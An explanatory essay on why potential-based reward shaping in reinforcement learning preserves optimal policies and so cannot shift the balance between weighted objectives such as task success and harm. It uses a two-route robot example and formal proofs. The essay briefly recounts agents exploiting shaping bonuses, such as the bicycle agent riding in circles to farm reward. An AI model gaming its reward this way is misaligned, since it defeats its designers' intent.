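# Why policy-invariant reward shaping cannot change the balance between competing objectives

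## Scalar rewards made of several terms, and what changing their balance means

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns how to act by trying things out and collecting numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to help the agent learn faster. Some extra rewards change what the agent ends up doing. Researchers call extra rewards policy-invariant if they leave the agent's best course of action unchanged. The best-known policy-invariant method, potential-based shaping, comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

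Many agents have more than one aim. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive, avoid breaking things on the way and not drain its battery. Its designers usually combine these aims into a single reward, and they may then find that the robot breaks too much for a little extra speed. Adding a policy-invariant shaping reward cannot fix this, because the trade-off is part of the robot's best course of action, which the shaping does not change. This argument depends on what "the trade-off" refers to.

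### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, lists the five parts of the process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor, and a reward function that gives a number for each move. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

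The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, provided the discount factor γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours policies that reach their goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at any given step.

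Moves may have uncertain results, so we compare policies by their expected return, the average over everything that might happen. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and several policies may tie.

The agent's reward is a single number per move. The reward hypothesis, a conjecture, holds that this is no real restriction, because any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Whether that is true depends, as Murphy remarks, on what one means by goals and purposes. Either way, an agent with three aims, trained in the standard way, still trains on one number, so somebody has to decide how to combine the aims into it.

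### Several aims in one number

The usual answer is a weighted sum. Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the components of the reward (task success, harm, effort) and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. Then

R = Σ wᵢRᵢ

Each product wᵢRᵢ is a term of the reward, and the sum of the terms, before shaping, is the base reward. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) call this way of combining objectives linear scalarisation and describe the weights as how the user expresses the relative importance of each objective.

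A weighted sum of rewards has a convenient property: it carries over from single moves to whole runs. Let rᵢ,ₜ be the amount of component i that the agent receives at step t. The return is then

G = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ,ₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

where Gᵢ is the return on component i alone. The middle step only changes the order of addition. It needs weights that stay the same throughout the run and a single γ for all components. Expectations of sums are sums of expectations, so for any policy π, with J for expected return,

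J(π) = Σᵢ wᵢJᵢ(π)

The list (J₁(π), J₂(π), …) is the policy's return vector, which gives the average task success, harm, effort and so on that the policy yields, before any weighting. The equation separates this vector from the weights, whereas a single reward number combines them. The return vector depends on the policy and the world but not on the weights, which the designer sets and no policy alters. Training can therefore be pictured as choosing from a fixed set of return vectors, with the weights determining how much each component counts.

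Other ways of combining several numbers into one do not behave like this. Mannion and colleagues also describe hypervolume scalarisation, which multiplies the components at each step. If an agent never receives task reward and harm on the same step, every product is zero, so all policies have the same scalar return however much their return vectors differ.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. A dominated policy is never optimal when all the weights are positive. The Pareto front consists of the achievable return vectors that no other dominates, so improving any of them on one component means losing something on another. Objectives compete, in the sense used here, when the front has more than one point. If a single policy is best on every component, the front has only one point and there is no trade-off to make.

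### A robot with two routes

A small example illustrates most of the argument. A robot receives a reward of 10 when it reaches a goal. The short route takes two moves and causes one unit of harm on the first. The long route takes three moves and causes no harm. The robot can also end the run immediately for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

On the short route, the task reward of 10 arrives on the second move and is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The harm occurs on the first move, so its −1 is not discounted. On the long route, the 10 arrives one move later and is discounted to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. With task first and harm second, the return vectors are (9, −1) for the short route, (8.1, 0) for the long route and (0, 0) for ending immediately.

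If the task has a weight of 1 and harm a weight of w, the short route is worth 9 − w and the long route is worth 8.1 for any w.

| Policy | Return vector (task, harm) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | (9, −1) | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8 | −1 |
| Long route | (8.1, 0) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| End at once | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a harm weight of 0.5 the short route wins, 8.5 to 8.1. The choice switches at a weight of 0.9, where the two routes tie. That figure has a plain meaning: it is what the third move costs. One more move of waiting shrinks the value of the goal from 9 to 8.1, and the optimal robot does a unit of harm to avoid the wait for as long as the harm is cheaper. (That the switching weight equals γ is an accident of these numbers. With γ = 0.99 the extra move would cost only 0.099, and the robot would already take the long route at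 a harm weight of 0.5.)

Ending at once is not on the Pareto front, because the long route does equally little harm and also completes the task. No positive pair of weights therefore selects ending at once. Both routes are on the front, as are the policies that choose between them at random. Choosing with a fair coin gives (8.55, −0.5), halfway along the line between the two routes. Its weighted return is the average of the two routes' weighted returns, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. At a weight of exactly 0.9, every point on the line has the same weighted return.

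### Weights, rankings and optimal policies

"Changing the balance" could mean changing the ratio of the weights, the ranking of all the policies, or the optimal policy. These are easy to confuse, but in the robot's case they do not always change together.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects which route is optimal. Doubling both weights doubles every number in the table's last four columns and leaves the order within each column unchanged. This is the simplest case of the positive linear transformation that Ng and colleagues cite from utility theory as harmless. From here on, "reweighting" means changing the ratio. A reweighting may still leave the outcome unchanged. If the harm weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, an increase of 60 per cent, the short route still scores higher, by 8.2 to 8.1, and the optimal robot does as much harm as before.

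Changing the weight can also change the ranking without changing the best policy. As the weight rises from 1 to 10, the short route falls from second place to last, passing "end at once" at a weight of 9, while the long route stays first. This makes no difference to a robot that finds the best policy available to it, but one that had not discovered the long route would take the short one at a weight of 1 and end at once at a weight of 10.

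Raising the weight from 0.8 to 1 is a smaller step than the last one, but it crosses the threshold of 0.9, so the optimal policy changes from the short route to the long one. The robot's return vector changes from (9, −1) to (8.1, 0). This is the only one of these adjustments that changes how much harm the optimal robot does.

From here on, "the balance" means the return vector of the policy that is optimal for the reward, and changing the balance means changing the optimal policy so that this vector changes. If several policies tie for optimal, the balance can be the return vector of any of them. With the components held fixed, the same ratio of weights gives the same ranking of policies, and the same ranking gives the same optimal policy. The reverse doesn't always hold, because different rankings can share an optimal policy and different ratios can give the same ranking.

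This definition uses the optimal policy because that is the policy the reward specifies, whereas a half-trained agent's policy also depends on the learning algorithm and on how long it has run. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) also describes computing an optimal policy as the primary application of a learnt reward function. The definition may still be too generous to the agent, because real training often stops well short of an optimal policy, and experiments are needed to show what a half-trained agent does.

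### What shaping was for

Shaping was developed to solve a problem unrelated to competing aims. The robot above earns nothing until it reaches the goal. That hardly matters when the goal is two or three moves away, but if it is two hundred moves away, a robot that starts out moving at random may never reach it, and so may never receive a reward to learn from. Researchers call such rewards sparse. A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can help by giving the robot small rewards along the way.

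*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces reward shaping to B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning in the 1930s, by way of attempts in the 1990s to train physical robots. In its modern form, the designer adds a shaping reward F to the base reward R and trains the agent on R + F, but still judges it by R alone. This is a problem because the agent learns to maximise R + F rather than R.

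In a standard cautionary example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to the passage Klassen quotes from their paper, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. Mannion and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for staying balanced, but in the quoted passage it is for progress towards the goal. Murphy gives a football example, in which an agent with a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

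Klassen illustrates the bicycle's problem with a small numerical example. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the last move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every move toward the goal also gets a bonus of 3, a step forward between positions gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Each trip forward and back then adds 1 to the total, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that goes straight to the goal.

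A bonus can do damage without causing behavior as conspicuous as riding in circles. Suppose the two-route robot, with its harm weight of 0.5, receives a bonus of 1 for every move that brings it nearer the goal, as each move on either route does. The short route earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in bonuses, which raises its total to 10.4. The long route has one more move, so it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which raises its total to 10.81. The optimal robot now takes the long route. This change happens to reduce harm, but the designer only meant to speed up learning and had not changed the harm weight. A careless bonus can therefore change the balance between objectives, and someone who has seen this happen might conclude that shaping in general can be used to do so.

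Ng and colleagues asked which added rewards are free of this side effect, and they traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses of the wrong form. The right form begins with a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor the agent applies to its other rewards. A move to a state of higher potential generally adds to the reward, and a move back down subtracts from it. In Klassen's row of four positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 (and 9 again at the goal) give the same bonus of 3 for each step forward along the row, but subtract 3 for each step back. The trip forward and back then loses 2, as it did without the bonus. It takes a proof to show why this cancellation protects the optimal policy in general, with discounting and chance included.

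The designer chooses Φ. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens it to a topographic map that guides the agent uphill towards the reward. The most common choice is based on distance. In the grid-world simulation of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), for example, a simulated person earns a reward only on reaching a goal square. To speed up that person's training, the researchers set the potential to the negative of the number of squares left to the goal, counted along rows and columns. They stress that this was an implementation detail for efficiency, and they did not include it in the reward of the robot they were studying.

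## Why potential-based shaping leaves the balance unchanged

The designer can choose any potential Φ, and the same policies stay optimal. The sufficiency half of Ng and colleagues' theorem establishes that if the shaping reward F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. (The other half, necessity, is roughly that no other form of added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.) *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that uses the theorem, restates it for any set of states, any set of actions and any discount factor.

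The proof takes a few lines of algebra and establishes more than the theorem claims. The argument about competing objectives depends on this additional result.

### The shaping rewards cancel

Take a run of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With their discounts, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call a sum like this telescoping. For a run of T moves,

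Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Only the potentials of the last state and the first state remain. If the run never ends, the last-state term shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed bounds. With γ = 0.9 and potentials no larger than 100, it is already below 0.003 after 100 moves. If the run does end, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, and the term is exactly zero. (Forgetting to do so can break the guarantee, and so can shaping with a different discount factor from the agent's own.) Writing G′ for the return with shaping, we get

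G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the proof in this form and compares shaping to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path taken. The total shaping reward along a path also depends on its endpoints, but discounting makes it depend on the path's length too. If the potential is zero at the end, the total depends only on the starting point.

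The equation holds for each run separately, whatever the agent did and however chance turned out. It must therefore also hold for the average over runs, so for every policy π

J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀)

If the starting state is random, the average of Φ(s₀) replaces the single fixed value. This average is still the same for every policy because the agent does not choose where it starts. The result therefore holds for any transition probabilities and any distribution of starting states, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out, so a designer can add the shaping without knowing either.

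The two-route robot gives a quick check. The careless bonus for each move nearer the goal paid more on the long route than on the short one. Now let the designer reward the same progress through a potential. Say the start is 3 metres from the goal, the harmful state on the short route is 1 metre away, and the two stops on the long route are 2 metres and 1 metre away. Let Φ be minus the distance, and zero wherever a run ends. The shaping rewards then come to

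Short route: (−0.9 + 3) + 0.9 × (0 + 1) = 2.1 + 0.9 = 3

Long route: (−1.8 + 3) + 0.9 × (−0.9 + 2) + 0.81 × (0 + 1) = 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3

Ending at once also earns 3, since it takes the robot from a potential of −3 to 0. The robot has to receive this reward even for giving up, because the reward favours none of the options only if all of them receive it. With a harm weight of 0.5, the three totals rise from 8.5, 8.1 and 0 to 11.5, 11.1 and 3.

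### Differences between policies stay the same

Subtract the equation for one policy from the equation for another, and the potential disappears:

J′(π₁) − J′(π₂) = J(π₁) − J(π₂)

Suppose the designer sets Φ(start) = 5 and leaves every other potential at zero. Any first move takes the robot out of the start and loses 5, and shaping doesn't change the reward for any later move. The short route now scores 3.5, the long route 3.1 and ending at once −5. The short route still scores 0.4 more than the long one, which still scores 8.1 more than ending at once.

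The theorem only concerns the best policies, but shaping preserves the whole ranking because it leaves the differences between policies unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that the whole ranking is preserved. A ranking doesn't record the size of those differences, which shaping also preserves. Doubling the reward keeps the robot's three options in the same order but doubles the short route's lead to 0.8, while shaping leaves the lead at 0.4. Klassen remarks that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best without shaping still falls 0.1 short with it.

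This also holds for agents that cannot reach the best policy. Shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy in any collection, such as those a small neural network can represent, remains the best. A robot that has never discovered the long route has to choose between taking the short route and ending at once, and the difference of 8.5 between those two is the same with any potential. Limiting what the agent can do may well change how much harm it causes, but adding a potential does not change which policy is best within those limits.

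### The same choice in every state

Telescoping compares whole policies from the start of a run. Klassen's slides instead derive the theorem one decision at a time, which shows why an optimal agent in the middle of a run also acts as it would without shaping.

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, an optimal agent takes an action with the highest Q*. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything that follows it:

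Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E averages over the states s′ that the action may lead to. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on the next action a′, it can move inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The part before the maximum is now the shaped reward. So the values Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfy the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards and potentials, that equation has only one bounded solution, and therefore

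Q*′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, the state's potential Φ(s). If turning left was worth 2 more than turning right, it is still worth 2 more. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise observes that the added term does not depend on the action. Course notes from MIT (2022) show that the value of any policy in each state also falls by Φ(s).

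The formula suggests an ideal potential, V*(s), which is the highest expected return available from state s. Klassen notes that with Φ = V* every state has an optimal value of zero in the shaped problem, which should make learning easy. For the robot with a harm weight of 0.5, V* is 8.5 at the start, 10 in the harmful state, and 9 and then 10 at the two stops on the long route. With these potentials, the first move earns 0 on the short route, −0.4 on the long route and −8.5 for ending at once. Every later move earns 0. The robot can now find out which route is better from the first reward, without reaching the goal, but the short route is still ahead by 0.4, as it was before shaping.

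### From returns to objectives

The argument about competing objectives needs three premises.

1. The optimal policy fixes the balance.
2. The differences in expected return between policies fix which policies are optimal.
3. Potential-based shaping changes none of these differences.

It follows that potential-based shaping does not change the balance.

Premise 1 holds by definition, though ties complicate it slightly. At a harm weight of exactly 0.9, the two routes tie. Shaping keeps both optimal, but it may affect which one an algorithm learns. At any other weight there is no tie, because only one route is optimal.

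Premise 2 follows from arithmetic. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so only differences in expected return matter. Shaping also leaves the ranking unchanged for a more cautious agent, which ranks policies by the average of their worst runs instead of the average of all runs. From a given starting state, shaping changes the return of every run by the same constant, so the average of the worst runs changes by that constant too.

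Premise 3, the telescoping result, is the only premise that depends on the form of the shaping reward. A critic of the conclusion should probably start by showing that the shaping terms don't cancel in the case at hand.

None of the argument's premises involves weights, so it also applies to an agent with a single aim. The weights combine the robot's several aims into a 0.4 lead for the short route before the designer adds a potential. To reverse the choice, the designer has to reduce that lead by more than 0.4. Raising the harm weight from 0.5 to 1 does this because it lowers the short route's return by 0.5 and leaves the long route's unchanged. Adding a potential changes both returns by the same amount, so the short route still leads by 0.4.

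### Why a larger potential does not deter the agent

Even a very large potential leaves the balance unchanged. Suppose the designer gives the harmful state a potential of −100 and every other state zero, and the robot must pass through the harmful state to reach a goal worth 10. The shaping penalizes the robot for entering the harmful state, but it also rewards the robot for leaving, and after discounting the reward exactly cancels the penalty. The shaping therefore gives the robot no net reason to avoid that route.

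The robot does lose a lot when it enters the harmful state: 0.9 × (−100) − 0 = −90. When it leaves, however, it receives 0 − (−100) = 100. That reward comes one move later, so it counts for 0.9 × 100 = 90 and cancels the loss. These are the rewards on the short route, with a harm weight of 0.5:

| Move | Base reward | Shaping reward | Sum | Sum after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to harmful state | −0.5 | −90 | −90.5 | −90.5 |
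| Harmful state to goal | 10 | 100 | 110 | 99 |
| Whole route | | | | 8.5 |

The long route never enters the harmful state and still scores 8.1. The short route still scores 0.4 more, as it did before. A potential of −1,000,000 would subtract 900,000 from the robot's return when it enters the state and add 900,000, after discounting, when it leaves.

If the robot stays in the harmful state, it never collects the reward for leaving, but each further move inside the state earns 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10. After discounting, these rewards are worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90, so the robot gets the same amount back gradually. Bahrpeyma similarly notes that single moves in a cycle may carry a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its shaped total by looping. The loss would become permanent only if the run ended in the harmful state with the potential still at −100, which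 cannot happen because final states have zero potential.

The intuition that −100 must deter the robot is partly right. A robot that has entered the harmful state once, and has not yet learnt what leaving it is worth, has only the −90.5 to judge it by and may avoid the state for a long time. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora (2003) that makes this precise for agents that learn a table of values, one for each action in each state. For such an agent, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting each state's values at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as the agent chooses actions by comparing the values within a state. The potential of −100 thus acts as a very pessimistic first guess about every action in the harmful state.

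Experience corrects a wrong guess if the agent keeps trying the relevant actions. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes shaped policies as different during learning but converging to the same optimal policy. If a designer stops training early, the robot may still be taking the long route. It does less harm because it has not finished learning, and further training on the same reward would tend to undo the improvement.

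### Shaping the safety term alone

Perhaps the trouble is that the potential applies to the whole reward. The designer could leave the task term alone and shape only the harm term, in the hope of making harm count for more. To cover this case, give every component its own potential Φᵢ:

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

The telescoping argument applies to each component by itself, so J′ᵢ(π) = Jᵢ(π) − Φᵢ(s₀). Mannion and colleagues prove this as a step towards showing that shaping preserves the set of Pareto-optimal policies, which they also tested in experiments. Now put the weights back in:

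J′(π) = Σᵢ wᵢJ′ᵢ(π) = Σᵢ wᵢJᵢ(π) − Σᵢ wᵢΦᵢ(s₀)

The last sum depends only on the weights and starting potentials, not on π, so every policy loses the same amount. Applying the single potential Φ = Σᵢ wᵢΦᵢ to the total reward would give the same shaped reward. Shaping the harm term alone is the case in which all the other potentials are zero. If the harm term has a weight of 0.5 and its potential is −200 in the harmful state, the robot receives the rewards in the table above.

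Return vectors can be plotted as points, with task success on one axis and harm on the other. Shaping each objective with a separate potential shifts every point by the same amount, so the same point remains the best. Reweighting the objectives leaves the points in place but changes the direction in which the agent looks for the farthest one, so a different point can become the best.

This shift in returns can still mislead someone who monitors training. Suppose the harm term has a potential of −1 at the start and zero elsewhere. Every policy's return on the shaped harm term then rises by 1, so the short route's return goes from −1 to 0, which was the long route's return before shaping. A developer who tracks the shaped term would see the harm disappear from the log even though the robot did as much damage as before. To know the balance, the developer has to measure harm with the unshaped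 term.

Mannion and colleagues expect separate potentials to guide learning better when the objectives have little correlation. They prove that the potentials do not change which policies are Pareto-optimal.

### Potentials built from a safety measure

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged even when the potential Φ accurately measures how safe each state is. A designer who adds such a potential to the reward therefore does not make the optimal policy any safer.

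The proofs make no use of what Φ means, so no choice of Φ can change the balance between the objectives, at least at the optimum. In the most favourable case, suppose the designer wants the robot to behave as if the harm weight were 1, which would make the long route optimal. The designer knows the highest expected return from every state under that weight and uses these values as the potential. They are 8.1 at the start, 10 in the harmful state, and 9 and then 10 along the long route. The base reward keeps its harm weight of 0.5.

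The first move towards the short route then earns −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = 0.4. The first move towards the long route earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. All later moves on both routes earn 0. The short route's return is again higher by 0.4, even though the designer built the potential from perfect knowledge of the safer preferences.

The objection may owe its appeal to direct shaping, in which the agent receives the value of Φ itself at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking humanoid robots, compares this method with potential-based shaping. If the two-route robot received Φ directly on arriving in each state, a value of −100 in the harmful state would lower its score by 100, and leaving would restore none of it. The short route would score −91.5, and the robot would take the long one. Direct shaping can therefore change the balance. In this example it does so by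 reweighting the objectives, because every unit of harm comes with one arrival in the harmful state, and the penalty is equivalent to raising the harm weight from 0.5 to 100.5.

Potential-based shaping rewards only the improvement in Φ, and over a whole run these rewards add up to the same total on every route. A safety potential can still be useful if the weights are already right. With a harm weight of 1 in the base reward, the potential just described would give −0.1 for a first move towards the short route and 0 for one towards the long route, so the robot could learn to take the long route without having to reach the goal first.

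## Which reward functions are equivalent, and why a reweighted one is not

Potential-based shaping never changes the balance, and other changes to a reward sometimes leave it unchanged too. When a designer raises the robot's harm weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the robot still takes the same short route. The two rewards are not equivalent, though, and the difference appears when the robot's surroundings change or when it acts with some randomness.

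### The necessity half of the theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies and, roughly, that no other shaping is guaranteed to. Jenner and colleagues make the second claim precise. They call an added reward F optimality-preserving if R + F has the same optimal policies as R for every base reward R and every environment consistent with what the designer knows. A bonus that does not come from a potential does not meet this definition, so it changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of environment and base reward, though it may leave them unchanged for many others.

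The careless bonus of 1 for each move nearer the goal can reverse the choice of route or leave it unchanged, depending on the harm weight. Without the bonus, the short route's score exceeds the long route's by 0.9 minus the harm weight. The bonus adds 0.81 more to the long route than to the short one, so it reverses the choice for any harm weight between 0.09 and 0.9. Below 0.09, the short route still scores higher with the bonus, and above 0.9, the long route already scores higher without it.

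The general argument is similar. If F does not come from a potential, there are two paths from the same state with different discounted totals of F. If the agent can choose between these paths and the base reward slightly favours the one with the smaller total, adding F reverses the choice.

The 1999 proof assumes a designer who knows nothing about the environment, so that any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more than that. In a grid world, for example, they know that the robot cannot jump between distant squares, even if they don't know where the walls are. One might hope that this knowledge makes additional bonuses safe. Jenner and colleagues show that it often doesn't. Potential-based shaping remains the only safe form as long as, wherever two different next states are possible, the agent could have separate actions that lead to them. (Their proof assumes bounded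 rewards, endless runs and a discount factor below 1.)

In stating the necessity claim, Bahrpeyma allows for positive affine transformations, which multiply the reward by a positive constant and add another constant. Adding k to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state, but only if runs never end, because final states need a potential of zero. The careless bonus on the robot's two routes is such a constant, and it favours the long route because that route has more moves.

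### How much an agent's behaviour fixes about its reward

A designer who cares only about optimal policies can tolerate more changes to the reward than one who cares about everything the agent might do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made this difference precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They determined exactly which changes to the reward preserve each of several things computed from it in a given environment.

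| What stays the same | Changes to the reward that keep it the same |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| The softmax or entropy-regularised policy | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Preferences over lotteries of runs | Potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state; multiplying by a positive constant; any change on moves that the agent can never reach |

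A softmax agent mostly takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones. It chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. A*(s, a) is zero for the best action, and for any other action it is minus the return lost by taking it. An entropy-regularised agent instead receives an explicit bonus for choosing at random. The robot makes only one real decision, at the start, so both agents behave identically for the same β.

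With β = 1 and a harm weight of 0.5, the short route's value is 0.4 higher than the long route's. The robot takes the short route about 60 per cent of the time and the long route about 40 per cent, and it almost never ends at once. Adding a potential does not change these percentages, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Raising the harm weight to 0.7 halves the difference between the routes, and the short route's share falls to 55 per cent. The softmax robot therefore does less harm, although an optimal robot would still take the short route and do as much harm as before.

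Doubling both weights also doubles the short route's lead for the softmax robot, to 0.8, which raises that route's share to 69 per cent unless the designer halves β to compensate. Optimal policies therefore depend only on the ratio of the weights, but softmax policies with a fixed β also depend on their scale.

The table's second row also includes moving reward between chance outcomes. Suppose an action breaks a vase half the time. A penalty of 2 for each breakage and a penalty of 1 for each attempt have the same average, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a softer floor, where the vase breaks one time in ten, the first penalty averages 0.2 and the second still averages 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, two rewards that were equivalent before can have completely different averages. Potential-based shaping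 doesn't carry this risk, because the proof of its invariance doesn't use the transition probabilities.

The last row concerns lotteries over whole runs, such as a 96 per cent chance of the short route and a 4 per cent chance of ending at once. Preferences between lotteries show how much better one run is than another, as well as which is better. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, these preferences determine a utility function up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of a constant. Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards on single moves, this freedom amounts to positive rescaling plus potential-based shaping. The potential must be the same at every starting state, because a lottery can mix runs with different starts and unequal potentials would favour some of them.

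### Two harm weights with the same optimum

Harm weights of 0.5 and 0.7 both select the short route, by 8.5 to 8.1 and by 8.3 to 8.1. The change from one to the other belongs to the class in the table's first row, which Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. (Unlike Jenner and colleagues, they use the term for a single environment.) A new reward R′ belongs to the class if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number and satisfies

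E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. Ψ then gives the highest expected returns under the new reward.

With a harm weight of 0.7, let Ψ be 8.3 at the start, 10 in the harmful state, 9 and then 10 at the two stops on the long route, and zero after the run ends. The first move on the short route gives −0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.3, which equals Ψ(start) as required. The first move on the long route gives 8.1 and ending at once gives 0, both below 8.3. With a harm weight of 1, no Ψ works. The short route's first move gives 8, so Ψ(start) would have to be 8, but the long route's first move gives 8.1, which exceeds it.

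Changes in this class keep the optimal policies by definition, so they do not change the balance between objectives. The class is of little help to a designer, though, because checking whether a proposed change belongs to it requires knowing which actions are optimal, and the answer holds for only one environment. A designer can recognise potential-based shaping from its formula, without working out the optimal actions, and it preserves the whole ranking of policies in every environment.

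Changing the harm weight from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't preserve the whole ranking of policies. The long route is worth 8.1 under either weight. A policy that takes the short route 96 per cent of the time and otherwise ends at once is worth 0.96 × 8.5 = 8.16 with a harm weight of 0.5 and 0.96 × 8.3 = 7.97 with a weight of 0.7, so it ranks above the long route under the first weight and below it under the second.

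This disagreement has no effect as long as the short route always works. But if a door on that route jams in 4 per cent of runs, and a jam ends the run before the robot has earned anything or done any harm, the short route becomes the gamble just described. The robot with a harm weight of 0.5 still takes it and does 0.96 units of harm on average, while the robot with a harm weight of 0.7 takes the long route and does none.

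Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms may not find a globally optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. They left it to later work to determine exactly which changes to the reward function preserve that ranking.

### When a reweighting could be shaping in disguise

The example leaves open whether some other reweighting might turn out to be potential-based shaping, perhaps with a rescaling on top. Suppose that one does. Let w be the list of old weights and v the list of new ones. The assumption is that, for some positive constant c and some potential Φ, every move satisfies

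Σ vᵢRᵢ = c Σ wᵢRᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Now take the expected return of each side under a policy π. A weighted sum of rewards becomes the same weighted sum of returns, which we can write as v·J(π), where J(π) is the return vector. The potential contributes −Φ(s₀), by the telescoping argument. So

v·J(π) = c w·J(π) − Φ(s₀)

and, after moving one term across,

(v − cw)·J(π) = −Φ(s₀)

The right-hand side is the same for every policy, so the left-hand side must be too. This can happen in only two ways. Either v − cw is zero, so the new weights are c times the old ones and their ratio hasn't changed, or all the return vectors satisfy one linear equation. In the second case, the vectors lie on a line if there are two terms, in a plane if there are three, and in a hyperplane in general.

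The robot's return vectors are (9, −1), (8.1, 0) and (0, 0). The last two lie on the line of zero harm and the first does not, so no single line contains all three. Therefore, no genuine reweighting of this robot's reward can be potential-based shaping. When the weight changes from 0.5 to 0.7, ending at once gives 0, so Φ(s₀) must be 0. The long route then gives 8.1 × (1 − c) = 0, so c must be 1. With c = 1, the short route gives −1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = −0.2, but the equation requires 0.

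If the robot could not end the run at once, it would have only two options, and two points always lie on a line. The reward with a harm weight of 0.7 would then equal half the reward with a harm weight of 0.5, plus a potential difference. The potential is −4.05 at the start, −5 in the harmful state, −4.5 and then −5 on the long route, and zero at the goal. On the first move of the short route, for example, half the old reward is −0.25 and the potential difference adds 0.9 × (−5) + 4.05 = −0.45, giving the new reward of −0.7.

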